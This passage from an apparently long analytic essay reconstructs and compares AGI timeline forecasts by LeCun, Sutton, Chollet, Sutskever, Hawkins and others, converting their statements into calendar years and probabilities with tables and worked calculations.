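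In Seoul in October 2026, LeCun again gave no date in the remarks that reporters quoted. In *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, Nam (2026) reports that he spoke of a "huge gap to fill" between systems that understand language and systems that understand the real world. In *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, 박 (2026) reports that he repeated his view that AI will advance gradually in many fields, so no all-powerful system can appear suddenly.

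The table converts his dated statements into calendar years.

| Said in | Milestone | His words | In calendar years | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dec 2023 | Human-level AI | "clearly not in the next 5 years" | Not before Dec 2028 | DailyAI |
| Mar 2024 | A complete system of human-like range | "at least a decade and probably much more" | Not before Mar 2034 | Lex Fridman Podcast |
| Oct 2024 | His architecture works | "years", "if not a decade" | Perhaps as late as 2034 | *Meta’s AI chief says world models are key to ‘human-level AI’* |
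| Oct 2024 | Human-level AI | "years to decades" | No fixed range | The same report |
| Nov 2024 | Human-level AI | "quite possibly within a decade" | Nov 2029 to Nov 2034 if everything goes well | Podcast interview |
| Jan 2025 | A new paradigm emerges | "within the next three to five years" | 2028 to 2030 | World Economic Forum |
| Jul 2025 | Researchers are on a good path | "no less than five years", "probably more" | Not before Jul 2030 | Digital Watch |
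| Jul 2025 | Human-level AI | "possibly within the next decade" | Possibly by Jul 2035 | Digital Watch |
| Nov 2025 | Significant progress towards a new paradigm | "the next five to ten years" | Nov 2030 to Nov 2035 | The Singju Post, with the label corrected |
| Feb 2026 | Superintelligence | "Possibly not in mine" | Possibly not by the mid-2040s, if he meant his lifetime | MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East |
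| Apr 2026 | Human-level AI | "not yet" within five years, even "at the very best" | Not before Apr 2031 | Brown University |

### What "quite possibly within a decade" meant

LeCun's November 2024 interview is the easiest to cite as evidence that his timeline is short, but it can be read in two very different ways.

One reading takes the opening words at face value. "Quite possibly" could mean anything from about 25 to 80 percent, and 50 percent is near the middle. LeCun also compared himself with Altman and Hassabis, who both expect AGI fairly soon. So he would have been giving about even odds of human-level AI by November 2034. His best case starts at five years, which leaves almost no chance before November 2029, so the whole 50 percent falls in the five years after that. The yearly chance in that period would be 1 − 0.50^(1/5), or about 13 percent.

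The other reading starts from the condition. Let g be the chance that everything goes well, and suppose that human-level AI is then certain to arrive by November 2034. Let q be the chance that it arrives by that date even though something goes wrong. The total is

P = g + (1 − g)q.

If "almost certainly not going to happen" means a 5 percent chance of everything going well, and nothing else can produce human-level AI in time, P is 5 percent. A more generous estimate puts both chances, g and q, at 10 percent, which makes P 19 percent. The yearly chance from late 2029 to late 2034 is then between 1 and 4 percent.

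Getting back to even odds with g at 5 percent would require q to be about 47 percent. LeCun would have to believe that human-level AI has nearly an even chance of arriving within the decade even if the research does not go well. But he had just said that its arrival within five to ten years depends on the research going well.

The one reasonable defense of the even-odds reading is that LeCun may have meant the warning mainly for the early end of the range, so that five years would require everything to go right and nine or ten years would only require things to go reasonably well. People do talk like that, and the interview alone doesn't rule it out.

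His other statements make it unlikely. In March 2024 he said "probably much more" than a decade, and in October, a month before the podcast, "years to decades". In July 2025 he said both "possibly within the next decade" and "probably more" in the same answer, which repeats the November statement in milder wording. In the best case he gave in his April 2026 lecture, researchers will only just have become convinced by April 2031 that they are on a good path. If there is no chance of human-level AI before then, even odds by November 2034 would require a yearly chance of about 17 percent, starting immediately.

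So the small chance is the better reading. The exact figure is a matter of judgement, but 10 to 25 percent by the end of 2034 seems to fit everything he has said. He has said "possibly" too often for 5 percent to be right. His estimate is therefore at or below the bottom of the range that ordinary readers give "quite possibly". He was using the phrase for the most favourable outcome that could happen, as people in the battery experiments did with "possible". His median date is later than 2034, but he has never stated it. Something in the 2040s would be a reasonable guess, but it should not be recorded as his forecast.

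### Whether his view moved

Taken literally, LeCun's earliest date for human-level AI moved closer in 2024. In March he said it would take "at least a decade", which rules out any date before 2034, but in November he allowed for one as early as 2029. He may have become more hopeful about his research in those eight months. But people use round phrases like "at least a decade" in conversation without meaning that nine years is impossible, and what he thought most likely didn't change. In 2024, 2025 and 2026 he said that human-level AI would probably take longer than his earliest date, each time because of obstacles that nobody has seen yet.

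His emphasis changed more, and it seems to have depended on who was asking. When Fridman began with "You often say" that AGI is not coming soon, LeCun defended that view. When Thompson called him very optimistic about AI, LeCun agreed and said human-level AI might come fairly soon before adding the qualifications. At the Hudson Forum, he was arguing against people who thought it was just around the corner. A single clip from any of these occasions would give a misleading idea of his timeline.

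His earliest date has also moved later as time has passed. In December 2023 he ruled out human-level AI for the next five years, and in April 2026 he did so again, which moved the date from the end of 2028 to the spring of 2031. If he had kept the first date, the second figure would have been less than three years. "Five years" may simply be his phrase for "not soon", but even so, more than two years of progress in AI did not lead him to bring the date closer. Hassabis, by contrast, said in May 2026 that AGI was possible within five years, according to The Decoder (2026), so LeCun could no longer say, as he had in 2024, that the two of them roughly agreed.

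LeCun's date for the new method has also slipped. In January 2025 he expected a new paradigm to emerge in three to five years. That November, the month he left Meta to build the new method, he spoke of significant progress towards a new paradigm in five to ten years. The second answer was a quick reply at the end of a panel and may have been looser than he intended. If he meant it, his estimate moved from 2028–2030 to 2030–2035 in ten months.

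## Sutton's dates and the change he made in 2026

Sutton's forecast is much easier to record than LeCun's because he gives probabilities. For about ten years he gave human-level AI, or something close to it, a 25 percent chance by 2030 and a 50 percent chance by 2040. In July 2026 he apparently lowered the 2030 figure to 10 percent and kept the 2040 figure. He has been less consistent about what he is forecasting, which he has described sometimes as creating human-level AI and sometimes as understanding intelligence.

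### Ten years of the same numbers

The forecast goes back at least to the slides for Sutton's talk *Creating Human-level AI*, which are on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI. The slides are undated, but he almost certainly gave the talk at the institute's January 2015 conference. On one slide, he used the trend in the strength of Go programs to project that a computer would be world champion in 2025. He is unlikely to have made that projection after March 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players.

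Sutton wrote that no one knows when human-level AI will first exist, and then made "an educated guess about the probability distribution":

- 25 percent by 2030
- 50 percent by 2040
- 10 percent never

He also advised his audience to take the possibility into account in their career plans.

Sutton's 10 percent for "never" is mostly the chance of a catastrophe. He said plainly that human-level AI is possible, because he thinks people are biological machines and somebody will eventually work out how they function. He put the chance that it will happen at 90 percent, and the exception he named was that humanity might destroy itself first. He thought it unlikely that anyone could forbid or control the technology, since it is worth too much to too many independent groups. If human-level AI does arrive, his numbers imply a median date of about 2038. He doesn't seem to have repeated the figure for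 "never" since, so it should not go into a record of his current view.

Sutton was less specific in February 2016. He wrote in the abstract of a talk, *The Future of AI* (UBC Computer Science, 2016), that superintelligence was "not imminent" but might well come "within our lifetimes".

Sutton gave probabilities again in a 2024 podcast interview, putting the chance of "understanding intelligence" by 2030 at 25 percent. When an interviewer pointed out that he had spoken of decades, he said researchers should strive for 2030 anyway: "we probably won't succeed, but you have to try". So 2030 was both a date in his forecast and a goal he thought researchers would probably miss. DataFunTalk's *Interview with Rich Sutton on Continuous Learning, Reinforcement Learning*, an undated summary of what may be the same interview, adds a 50 percent chance by 2040.

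A summary like that would be weak evidence by itself, but Sutton gave the same two numbers in March 2025, when he won the Turing Award. BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”* reports that he saw a one-in-four chance that someone would be able to create human-like intelligence by 2030, and a 50/50 chance by 2040.

### Why 2030 and 2040

Both years rest on an assumption about computer power. Right after the probabilities, Sutton showed a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec and wrote that the computer power $1,000 can buy doubles every 18 months. He explained the connection two years later, in Synced's *Interview with Dr.Richard Sutton* (2017). He said people had long expected computers to be powerful enough for strong AI by 2030, but strong AI also needs algorithms, which nobody had yet. Researchers might find them by 2030, he said, or the hardware might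 be adequate by then and the smartest people might need ten more years to catch up.

This would explain the two numbers. Hardware stops being the obstacle around 2030, with a one-in-four chance that the algorithms are ready by then, and 2040 allows another decade to find them. This is a reconstruction, since Sutton did not connect the percentages to the hardware this explicitly. If it is right, the forecast depends on computing continuing to get cheaper. BetaKit attached the same condition in 2025. Sutton doesn't seem to have said how much lower the probabilities would be if prices stopped falling.

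Sutton now worries less about hardware. In his 2025 talk on OaK, he named inadequate learning algorithms as the biggest bottleneck, according to notes by the blogger galtay. In August 2026 he told Sequoia Capital that "our computers are so fast" that a complete mind is "within reach". If the reconstruction is right, the hardware has arrived roughly on schedule, and what's still missing is the algorithms, which he thought might take until 2040.

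### Keen Technologies and the 2030 prototype

In September 2023 Sutton joined Keen Technologies, John Carmack's start-up, while keeping his post at the University of Alberta. Carmack, a programmer best known for the video games *Doom* and *Quake*, had raised $20 million for the company the year before. According to Amii's *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023), the two were focused on developing "a genuine AI prototype by 2030", including "AGI signs of life".

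Two headlines gave 2030 as the date for finished human-level AI: Taproot Edmonton's *Tech pioneers partner to create artificial general intelligence by 2030* (2023) and TweakTown's *John Carmack reckons we'll see an artificial general intelligence fully realized*. The TweakTown article attributes that date to Carmack, while Sutton reportedly said that 2030 was a possibility for a prototype. Sutton was quite modest at the launch. Taproot Edmonton reported that he called it "truly audacious" for a small team to compete with companies that have thousands of technical staff and spend billions of dollars. After saying that they could compete, he added, "or at least we can make a contribution".

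A prototype that shows signs of life is a new method working at small scale, and it can come well before human-level AI. Sutton could aim to build one by 2030 and still think, as he did in 2024, that nobody was likely to understand intelligence by then. The 2030 goal should have its own entry, with the probability left blank.

### Shanghai, July 2026

On July 13, 2026, Sutton announced that he was leaving Keen to start Oak Lab with Khurram Javed. He said the startup would take "a slightly different path toward understanding intelligence" (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). He praised Carmack but criticized the field, calling its deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of "fundamentally new ideas".

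Six days later, Sutton spoke at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Jin (2026), in *“经验时代”的ChatGPT时刻何时到来？* ("When will the ChatGPT moment of the 'era of experience' arrive?"), describes how the new numbers came up. Sutton had argued two days earlier that AI was moving from an era of human data to an era of experience, and an audience member asked what the ChatGPT moment of that era would look like. Sutton said that in a sense it had already happened, because the public had realized that learning from experience matters. He said another milestone would be a general-purpose robot that learns a new skill after experiencing it once.

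In discussing how long all this would take, Sutton gave his "standard prediction" of when people will understand intelligence at a deep level, with a 10 percent chance by 2030 and a 50 percent chance by 2040. He apologized for how wide the prediction was, and he gave no date for the robot.

胡, another reporter at the same forum, paraphrased Sutton as saying that human-level AI might take 5, 10 or even 20 years, which means July 2031, 2036 or 2046, but gave no probabilities. If the yearly chance implied by the percentages for the 2030s also holds in the 2040s, the chance of human-level AI by those dates is about 13, 35 and 64 percent. The two reports are therefore consistent, as long as 5 years is not read as a median.

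### How much the forecast changed

The formula for the yearly chance gives the size of the change, if the old and new numbers refer to the same event. For the ten years from the end of 2030 to the end of 2040, the old numbers give

h = 1 − (0.50/0.75)^(1/10) ≈ 0.040,

and the new ones give

h = 1 − (0.50/0.90)^(1/10) ≈ 0.057.

Sutton named only the first and last years in this table, and the ones in between assume a constant yearly chance:

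| By the end of | Until 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% | 10% |
| 2032 | 31% | 20% |
| 2035 | 39% | 33% |
| 2038 | 46% | 44% |
| 2040 | 50% | 50% |

In 2026, Sutton kept his median date at 2040 but moved 15 percentage points of probability from the years up to 2030 to the decade after, raising that decade's chance of containing the milestone from 25 to 40 percent. The change matters a lot for planning the next five years but very little for planning for 2040.

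Part of the drop is due to the sixteen months that passed between the BetaKit interview and the forum in Shanghai without anyone reaching the milestone. If the 25 percent was spread evenly from March 2025 to the end of 2030, the yearly chance was 4.8 percent. By July 2026 four and a half years were left, which would leave a 20 percent chance by 2030 and 46 percent by 2040. Sutton's new figures were 10 and 50 percent, so he must also have become more pessimistic about the next few years and slightly more optimistic about the 2030s.

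If the same calculation starts in January 2015, with the 25 percent spread evenly over 16 years, eleven and a half years without success should have lowered Sutton's forecast to about 8 percent by 2030 and 38 percent by 2040. By that standard he is now more optimistic than he was in 2015. But an even spread is probably wrong for the early years. If he thought the hardware would only be good enough around 2030, he would have assigned nearly all of the 25 percent to the last few years before then, and the lack of success in earlier years would have given him little reason to change his forecast. He could therefore repeat the same numbers for a decade without being inconsistent, and his first real reason to lower the 2030 figure would have come only recently.

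He also may not have meant to change anything. A "standard prediction" sounds like one he has made many times, and his 2015 forecast already gave "never" a 10 percent chance. He, the interpreter or the reporter could have attached that number to the wrong part of the forecast. The phrase "at a deep level" might also describe a harder milestone than the one he had in mind before. Jin gives no reason for the lower number, and only a recording could rule out such a mistake.

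Still, Sutton probably meant to lower his estimate. He gave the lower number when 2030 was only four and a half years away, and he had just conceded at the same forum that he could not yet build OaK. He had also announced a company the week before, and most founders would rather sound hopeful at such a time. For now, 10 percent is the best figure for his current view, though it comes from one report in translation.

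### What "understanding intelligence" means

The event has changed its name more often than the numbers have changed:

| Said in | Event | By 2030 | By 2040 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably Jan 2015 | Human-level AI is first created | 25% | 50% | Sutton |
| Probably 2024 | People understand the fundamentals of intelligence | 25% | 50% | DataFunTalk |
| Mar 2025 | Someone is able to create human-like intelligence | 25% | 50% | BetaKit |
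| Jul 2026 | People understand intelligence at a deep level | 10% | 50% | Jin |

Sutton treats understanding intelligence and creating it as nearly the same thing. In 2015 he defined creating human-level AI as the point at which people understand the principles of intelligence "well enough to design and create beings as intelligent as ourselves". Amii's *Richard Sutton’s AI Week Keynote* (2022) describes the prize as understanding intelligence well enough to create, or become, beings of greater intelligence. On this view, understanding intelligence requires being able to build it, so a theory that explained the mind but gave nobody a working design wouldn't qualify.

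Even so, a finished machine might not immediately follow the understanding needed to build it. Sutton's agent has to learn from its own experience, and a robot can gain experience only as fast as events happen in the physical world. The first such agent might need years to match an adult, although Sutton told Sequoia Capital that its owners could then copy it, so later agents would not have to start from scratch. If understanding comes three years before the machine, the new curve gives a 20 percent chance of human-level AI by 2035, instead of 33 percent, and a 40 percent chance by 2040. The median moves to 2043. Sutton has not said how long he expects the gap to be, but he tends to use the same numbers for both events, which suggests that he thinks it is short.

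Human-level AI could also be built before anyone understands how it works. Engineers have already built systems whose abilities surprised them, and Sutton called language models' skill with language "totally unanticipated" in the same interview. If a larger version of today's systems reached human level and nobody could explain why, human-level AI would exist before Sutton's milestone was reached. He considers this unlikely. "I don't think that's the direction that's going to lead to full intelligence", he told BetaKit about language models. His forecast therefore includes very little probability for that route, and a reader who thinks it more likely has to add that probability separately.

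Sutton's 50 percent by 2040 is a forecast for the whole field. In 2015 he asked when "people" would understand intelligence and when human-level AI would "first be created". He presented his own plan separately, as one approach among several, including brain emulation and Bayesian methods. BetaKit used the word "someone" when reporting his forecast. In Shanghai he said "we", which could mean Oak Lab, but he had introduced the forecast as one about humanity. He does not seem to have put a number on OaK's chance of success, but the chance he gives it cannot be higher than 50 percent and is presumably a good deal lower, since other people might find the principles first.

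### Oak Lab and the 20-watt target

Sutton and Javed gave nearer dates for parts of the work when they spoke to Sequoia Capital in August 2026. Sutton said they hoped to have "massively superior" continual deep learning "in the next couple years", or by about 2028. Continual deep learning is step 2 of the 12 in the Alberta Plan. He called it almost the most important step, because a system that can keep learning can also keep its world model up to date. They gave no dates for the later steps, in which the agent has to find its own abstractions.

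The 2028 date will be hard to check from outside. Javed said results would almost certainly get worse before they got better, because Oak Lab is starting a new kind of algorithm from scratch while the large labs have spent years improving theirs. That is reasonable to expect of a new method, but it means that poor results in 2027 would be weak evidence against the company, and that the two founders could keep believing in their approach for quite a while even if it were wrong.

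Javed gave the other date, which is for a network that Oak Lab wants. It would have a trillion weights, never stop learning, and run on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses. Javed said this was impossible with current technology, because just holding a trillion weights in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. But he thought it could "totally" be possible with the right algorithms in five to ten years, or between August 2031 and August 2036.

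Sutton defended this with the old rule from his 2015 slides. If computers improve by a factor of two every 18 months, then in ten years they improve by

2^(10/1.5) ≈ 102,

or about a hundredfold. A learner that needs 2,000 watts today would need 20 watts in 2036. The arithmetic is right for ten years, but Sutton said that "five to ten years" was worth a factor of a hundred, and five years give only

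2^(5/1.5) ≈ 10.

To reach the target by 2031, Oak Lab would have to be able to run its learner on about 200 watts now, or make up the difference with better algorithms.

The doubling time matters just as much. The 18 months on the slides referred to how much computing $1,000 buys, while the 20-watt target depends on how much computing a watt of power supports. These two don't have to improve at the same speed. A chip can become cheaper because the factory makes more of them, for example, and use just as much electricity as before. The table shows what happens to the plan if efficiency doubles more slowly:

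| Efficiency doubles every | Improvement in ten years | 2,000 watts falls to 20 by | Power needed today to reach 20 watts by 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 102 times | 2036 | 202 watts |
| 24 months | 32 times | 2039 | 113 watts |
| 30 months | 16 times | 2043 | 80 watts |

If each doubling takes a year longer, the plan takes almost seven years longer. The starting point is also uncertain, because Sutton made the 2,000 watts a condition: "If you can do it with 2,000 watts today", it will take 20 in ten years. When an interviewer asked whether they could, Javed answered that they could be even more efficient than that now, "with the right algorithm", which they are still working on. Better hardware alone can cut the power a hundredfold to 20 watts only if a 2,000-watt version exists first, so every year spent looking for the algorithm delays the date, unless the first version needs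 less power.

Neither date is a forecast of human-level AI. A trillion-weight network could learn all day on 20 watts and still be much less capable than a person if it formed poor abstractions or planned badly. The first human-level machine could also come earlier and use far more power, since a laboratory that knew how to build one would be unlikely to wait ten years to save electricity. Reducing the power to 20 watts would then make such machines cheaper to run, and there could be more of them.

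## Dates from other critics with designs of their own

Besides LeCun and Sutton, at least three critics with designs of their own have said when human-level AI might arrive. François Chollet names 2030, but it is unclear whether he means the most likely date or the earliest. Ilya Sutskever said in November 2025 that a machine able to learn as well as a person was five to twenty years away. Jeff Hawkins has said it could take decades or, on an optimistic view, a few years. John Carmack's clearest date is for a prototype. David Silver and Gary Marcus do not seem to have said when they expect human-level AI.

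### Chollet's design: the shortest program that fits

Chollet wrote Keras, a software library for building neural networks, and devised ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests meant to show whether a system can solve unfamiliar kinds of problems. After ten years at Google, he left to found a lab called Ndea with Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, according to The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI*. Y Combinator, an investor in Ndea, lists the team size as 15 on its page *Ndea*.

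Ndea works on program synthesis, the search for a program that reproduces a set of examples. Suppose that in the examples, 1 becomes 3, 2 becomes 5 and 3 becomes 7. A neural network may be nearly right on all three but far off when the input is 1,000. A program synthesizer looks for a rule such as "double it and add one", which also works for inputs that weren't in the examples.

Many different programs fit any set of examples, so the synthesizer needs a way to choose. Chollet uses the minimum description length principle, which favours the program with the smallest total

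L(program) + L(data | program),

where the first term is the length of the program and the second is the length of the corrections needed to get the data back exactly. With a thousand examples, a program that merely lists them all is far too long, and a short rule that gets half of them wrong needs too many corrections. The rule that wins is short and accurate, and Chollet expects such rules to hold up better on new cases.

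The search is the hard part. If each step of a program can be any of 50 instructions, there are 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷, possible ten-step programs. Gradient descent doesn't help, because changing one instruction can make a nearly correct program useless, so there is no slope to follow. At its launch, Ndea planned to use deep learning to guide the search. If a network could narrow the choice to three plausible instructions at each step, there would be only 3¹⁰, or 59,049, programs to try.

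By March 2026 Chollet was describing a more radical plan to rebuild machine learning from the bottom up, with short symbolic programs in place of networks and a method he calls "symbolic descent" in place of gradient descent. Summify's *ARC-AGI-3, Beyond Deep Learning & A New Approach To ML*, a machine-made summary of an interview he gave that month, says he thinks AGI could be fewer than 10,000 lines of code working on a large store of knowledge. Such a program would take little computing power to run once somebody had it, but its length is a poor guide to how long it will take to find.

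### Why Chollet's timeline shortened

In 2025 Chollet reportedly cut his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five, which moved the date from the mid-2030s to about 2030. He probably did so because the leading systems had begun to work differently. He had long argued that training bigger networks on more text gives them more memorized skills but not the ability to handle a new kind of problem. In The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*, he identifies 2024 as the pivotal year, when researchers turned to test-time adaptation, in which a system keeps searching or adjusting itself while it works on a problem. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, then did far better on his first test than larger models without this ability. According to Summify, he took this as a sign that a new capability had emerged.

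So Chollet could shorten his timeline for AGI without withdrawing his criticism that scaling alone would fail, because the companies had stopped relying on scaling alone.

An older remark of Chollet's can give the opposite impression. In 2024 he said that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by "five to 10 years", and TechRadar ran this as a quote of the day in October 2026 (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*). It isn't a forecast. If he already thought in 2024 that AGI was about ten years off, the remark would literally mean that AGI would have arrived between 2024 and 2029 without OpenAI. He was more likely complaining that one approach was taking up everyone's attention. The remark also predates his shorter timeline, which he probably owes in part to OpenAI's reasoning models.

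### Whether 2030 depends on Ndea

Chollet's latest date comes from the March 2026 interview on Lightcone, a podcast that Y Combinator produces. The first chapter of the episode, *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI*, is titled "AGI by 2030?" Summify reports his answer both as a prediction of AGI by 2030 and as a claim that it could arrive "as early as 2030". 2030 would be something like a median in the first version and a best case in the second. Both versions put AGI at about the time of the sixth or seventh ARC-AGI test. The third came out in March 2026, so he was assuming roughly one new test a year, and he evidently would not count success on the third as AGI. GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100 percent on that test with a special set-up, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

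According to the same summary, he gave his own approach a 10 to 15 percent chance of success, which is unusually low for a founder to say in public. The figure may refer only to the near future, since the summary speaks of "immediate success". The software that wrote the summary also misspells the company's name as "NDIA" throughout, so it may have dropped a qualification. But if the figure is about right, it limits how much the 2030 date can depend on his own approach succeeding.

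Suppose that 2030 is his median, and that Ndea has a 15 percent chance of producing AGI by then. Let q be the chance that AGI arrives by 2030 even if Ndea fails. Then

0.15 + 0.85q = 0.50,

which makes q about 41 percent. With a 10 percent chance for Ndea, q is 44 percent. Nearly all of his confidence would then come from other people's work, and mostly, one assumes, from the language-model companies. If 2030 is only the earliest date he can imagine, though, it might well depend on Ndea's success.

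The median reading fits the rest of the interview better. Chollet said that the current approach is producing results, but objected that it is wasteful because it needs so much data and computing power. This is a much milder criticism than LeCun's. It allows that someone could reach AGI inefficiently, and that Ndea or somebody else could find a more efficient method later. Still, the evidence is thin, so the entry for 2030 should have no probability attached and should include a note that two accounts of his words exist.

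### Sutskever's case for a better learner

Sutskever helped make scaling popular. He co-authored the 2012 paper on AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom, then co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). In an interview from his OpenAI years, which Patel published as *Why next-token prediction could surpass human intelligence*, he expected a "good multi-year window" in which AI would be very valuable but not yet AGI. He now runs Safe Superintelligence, a company with $3 billion in funding and no product.

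By November 2025 he had changed his mind about the method. He told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that the current approach would "go some distance and then peter out". He didn't believe a hundred times more scale would transform everything. He said the fundamental problem is that models generalize much worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, but will probably have a worse career than a student who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well.

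Sutskever argues that evolution doesn't fully explain why people learn fast. He accepts that it prepared us for vision and movement, so he thinks LeCun's favourite example, the teenager who learns to drive in a few hours, is weaker evidence than it seems, since a five-year-old can already recognize cars well enough to drive. But our ancestors did no mathematics or programming, and people still learn these from far less data than a model needs. He concludes that people have a better general method of learning, and that machines could have it too. The argument is suggestive, but mathematics may draw on older abilities that evolution did shape, such as a sense of space or quantity.

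The system he wants resembles a very bright 15-year-old. It would know little at first and would learn to be a programmer or a doctor on the job, after release. Part of the answer may be better value functions, the estimates of future reward that Sutton's agent also relies on, but he thinks they would mostly save computing time. He thinks the essential piece is some principle of learning that would explain why people generalize so well. He said he had many opinions about this principle but that circumstances made it hard to discuss them.

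This secrecy is the main weakness of his forecast as evidence. *Sutskever refuses to answer the Q*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes him for predicting machines that learn like people while admitting that nobody knows how to build them. The complaint is fair, because LeCun and Sutton have published enough for outsiders to judge whether their plans are on schedule, but Sutskever has not. Outsiders can't tell whether his date rests on excellent unpublished results or on a hunch.

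Sutskever did argue that a company the size of his could find the answer. AlexNet was trained on two graphics processors, and the experiments in the paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, used at most 64. Patel objected that OpenAI was thought to spend $5 billion to $6 billion a year on experiments, more than Safe Superintelligence had raised in total. Sutskever answered that large companies have to divide their computing among many products and projects. This makes it plausible that a small team could prove a new idea, but it gives no reason to expect the idea in 2032 rather than 2052.

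### What "5 to 20" years covers

Patel asked Sutskever when a system would be able to learn as well as a human and, as a result, become superhuman. Sutskever answered, "I think like 5 to 20" years, which is November 2030 to November 2045 counting from the day of the interview.

The milestone is an ability to learn, so a machine could reach it before it can do most jobs. Sutskever said that a person is not an AGI in the usual sense either, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning. He expects a period of trial and error after release, though its length is hard to predict. Patel pointed out that copies of one model could learn every job at the same time and then pool what they had learned, which people can't do. Sutskever agreed that very rapid economic growth was possible but said its speed was hard to predict.

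He gave no probability and no median. But his range limits what the median could be more than one might expect, as the formula for the yearly chance makes clear. If he sees a 10 percent chance of an earlier date and a 10 percent chance of a later one, the yearly chance within the range is

h = 1 − (0.10/0.90)^(1/15) ≈ 0.136.

The next table compares this with a looser reading, in which half the probability lies outside the range.

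| Probability outside the range | By Nov 2030 | By Nov 2045 | Yearly chance in between | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 90% | 13.6% | Late 2034 |
| 50% | 25% | 75% | 7.1% | Mid-2036 |

A constant yearly chance puts more of the probability in the early years. If he considers every year in the range equally likely, and a date before the range as likely as one after it, the median is the midpoint, May 2038. So a median in the mid-to-late 2030s is a reasonable guess, slightly earlier than Sutton's 2040. But he also allowed for a much later date. When Patel asked whether the company still planned to go straight to superintelligence without selling anything first, he said the plan might change if timelines turned out to be long, "which they might".

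He also said that human neurons may do more computing than people think. If so, a machine that learns as well as a person might need much more hardware in addition to a new idea, which could delay the whole effort. He did not say how likely this was or whether the upper end of his range allowed for it.

### Hawkins and the cortex

Hawkins designed the PalmPilot, an early hand-held computer, and founded Numenta in 2005 to work out how the brain produces intelligence. *Jeff Hawkins on neuromorphic AGI within 20 years*, a post by the researcher Steven Byrnes, explains his view that every part of the neocortex, the brain's outermost layer, runs the same algorithm. On this theory, the cortex consists of thousands of small units called columns, each of which learns its own models of objects through movement. When a finger moves over a coffee cup, for instance, a column records what the finger feels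 at each location, in a frame of reference attached to the cup. Other columns do the same for other fingers and for the eyes, and together they identify the object by a kind of vote. Numenta has been turning the theory into software in its Thousand Brains Project, which Hawkins and his colleague Viviane Clay discussed on The Jim Rutt Show in *Jeff Hawkins and Viviane Clay on the Thousand Brains Theory*.

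In a 2019 interview, Hawkins said that people could understand intelligence within decades rather than centuries, according to Summify's machine-generated summary. The title of Byrnes's post about an interview from that year gives a more specific figure of 20 years, which means 2039. Like Sutton, Hawkins treats understanding intelligence and building it as one problem, so his date for a theory is also roughly his date for building an intelligent machine.

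His better-known remark is much more hopeful. He said that building a machine that thinks like a person would not take Numenta decades and was "a matter of a few years, optimistically". People quote the remark without a date, but it was circulating by 2025. If "a few" means three to five, his optimistic estimate runs out by about 2030 at the latest and could have run out already.

The two statements don't have to conflict. Hawkins explicitly gave the few years as a best case and added only that he thought it possible. He may also have become more confident as the theory developed. Either way, the record should list 2039 as an approximate outer date, known at second hand, and should not convert the best case into calendar years. He does not seem to have given a new date in 2026, but he does attach a firm condition. In Life with Machines' *AI Isn’t Intelligent*, he argues that deep learning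 is only pattern matching and that true intelligence will emerge once somebody works out how the brain does it. If language models reached human level without any help from neuroscience, he would be wrong about the condition, even if his date looked accurate.

### Carmack, Silver and Marcus

In 2023, Carmack and Sutton announced a goal of building a prototype by 2030, which some headlines misreported as finished AGI. Carmack shares Sutton's view that agents should learn from their own experience, but he has been less specific about the design and has not published a plan as detailed as the Alberta Plan. Sutton left their partnership in July 2026, and Carmack does not seem to have repeated or withdrawn the goal since.

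Silver led the work on AlphaGo at DeepMind. In 2025 he and Sutton wrote an essay arguing that AI is entering an "era of experience". They want an agent to learn over a long life, with rewards based on measurable results in the world, such as a patient's blood pressure or an exam score, instead of a person's opinion of its answer. The design is close to Sutton's, but that doesn't mean Silver shares Sutton's percentages, since co-authors can agree on a method and differ by decades on when it will work.

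Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that neural networks should be combined with symbolic reasoning, in which a computer applies explicit facts and rules exactly. For example, a network might read a handwritten sum while an ordinary program does the addition. He gives dates before which he thinks AGI is unlikely to arrive. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AGI would not exist by the end of 2029. He could have made the same bet whether he expected human-level AI in 2035 or in 2100.

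Even a date for Marcus's design, a hybrid of neural networks and symbolic AI, would be hard to interpret, because parts of it may already be in use. A speaker on a World Science Festival panel argued that most of the recent progress has come from the "harness", the ordinary software around a language model, and that its loops, conditionals and Python interpreters are really symbolic AI. If that software counts, the hybrid has existed for some time without producing human-level AI. Marcus could reasonably reply that a model that calls a calculator still doesn't reason with explicit rules itself.

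### Researchers who want an addition

Hassabis is the clearest case among the researchers who doubt that language models are enough but would build on them. According to *AGI, ASI, A*I*, a blog post that collects such remarks, he has said that reaching AGI may take "one or two big innovations", and that Google DeepMind splits its effort about equally between scaling and innovation because he is betting that both are needed. He is a critic by the definition used here because he doesn't expect scaled-up language models to reach AGI alone, but he expects the final system to keep much of what exists now.

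Hassabis moved his date closer within a year. In January 2026 he gave AGI an even chance of arriving by the end of the decade. In October he told The Wall Street Journal's magazine that it could appear by 2028 or 2029, according to 24matins' French article *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (2026). The "dès 2028" in the headline means "as early as 2028", so the new date may be the early end of his range.

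The difference between one missing innovation and two matters more than the phrase "one or two" suggests. If each has an even chance of arriving by the end of 2029, independently of the other, the chance of having everything by then is 50 percent with one missing and 25 percent with two. Nobody can be sure in advance how many are missing. The same blog post quotes John Schulman, another co-founder of OpenAI, as saying "it's hard to know what we need."

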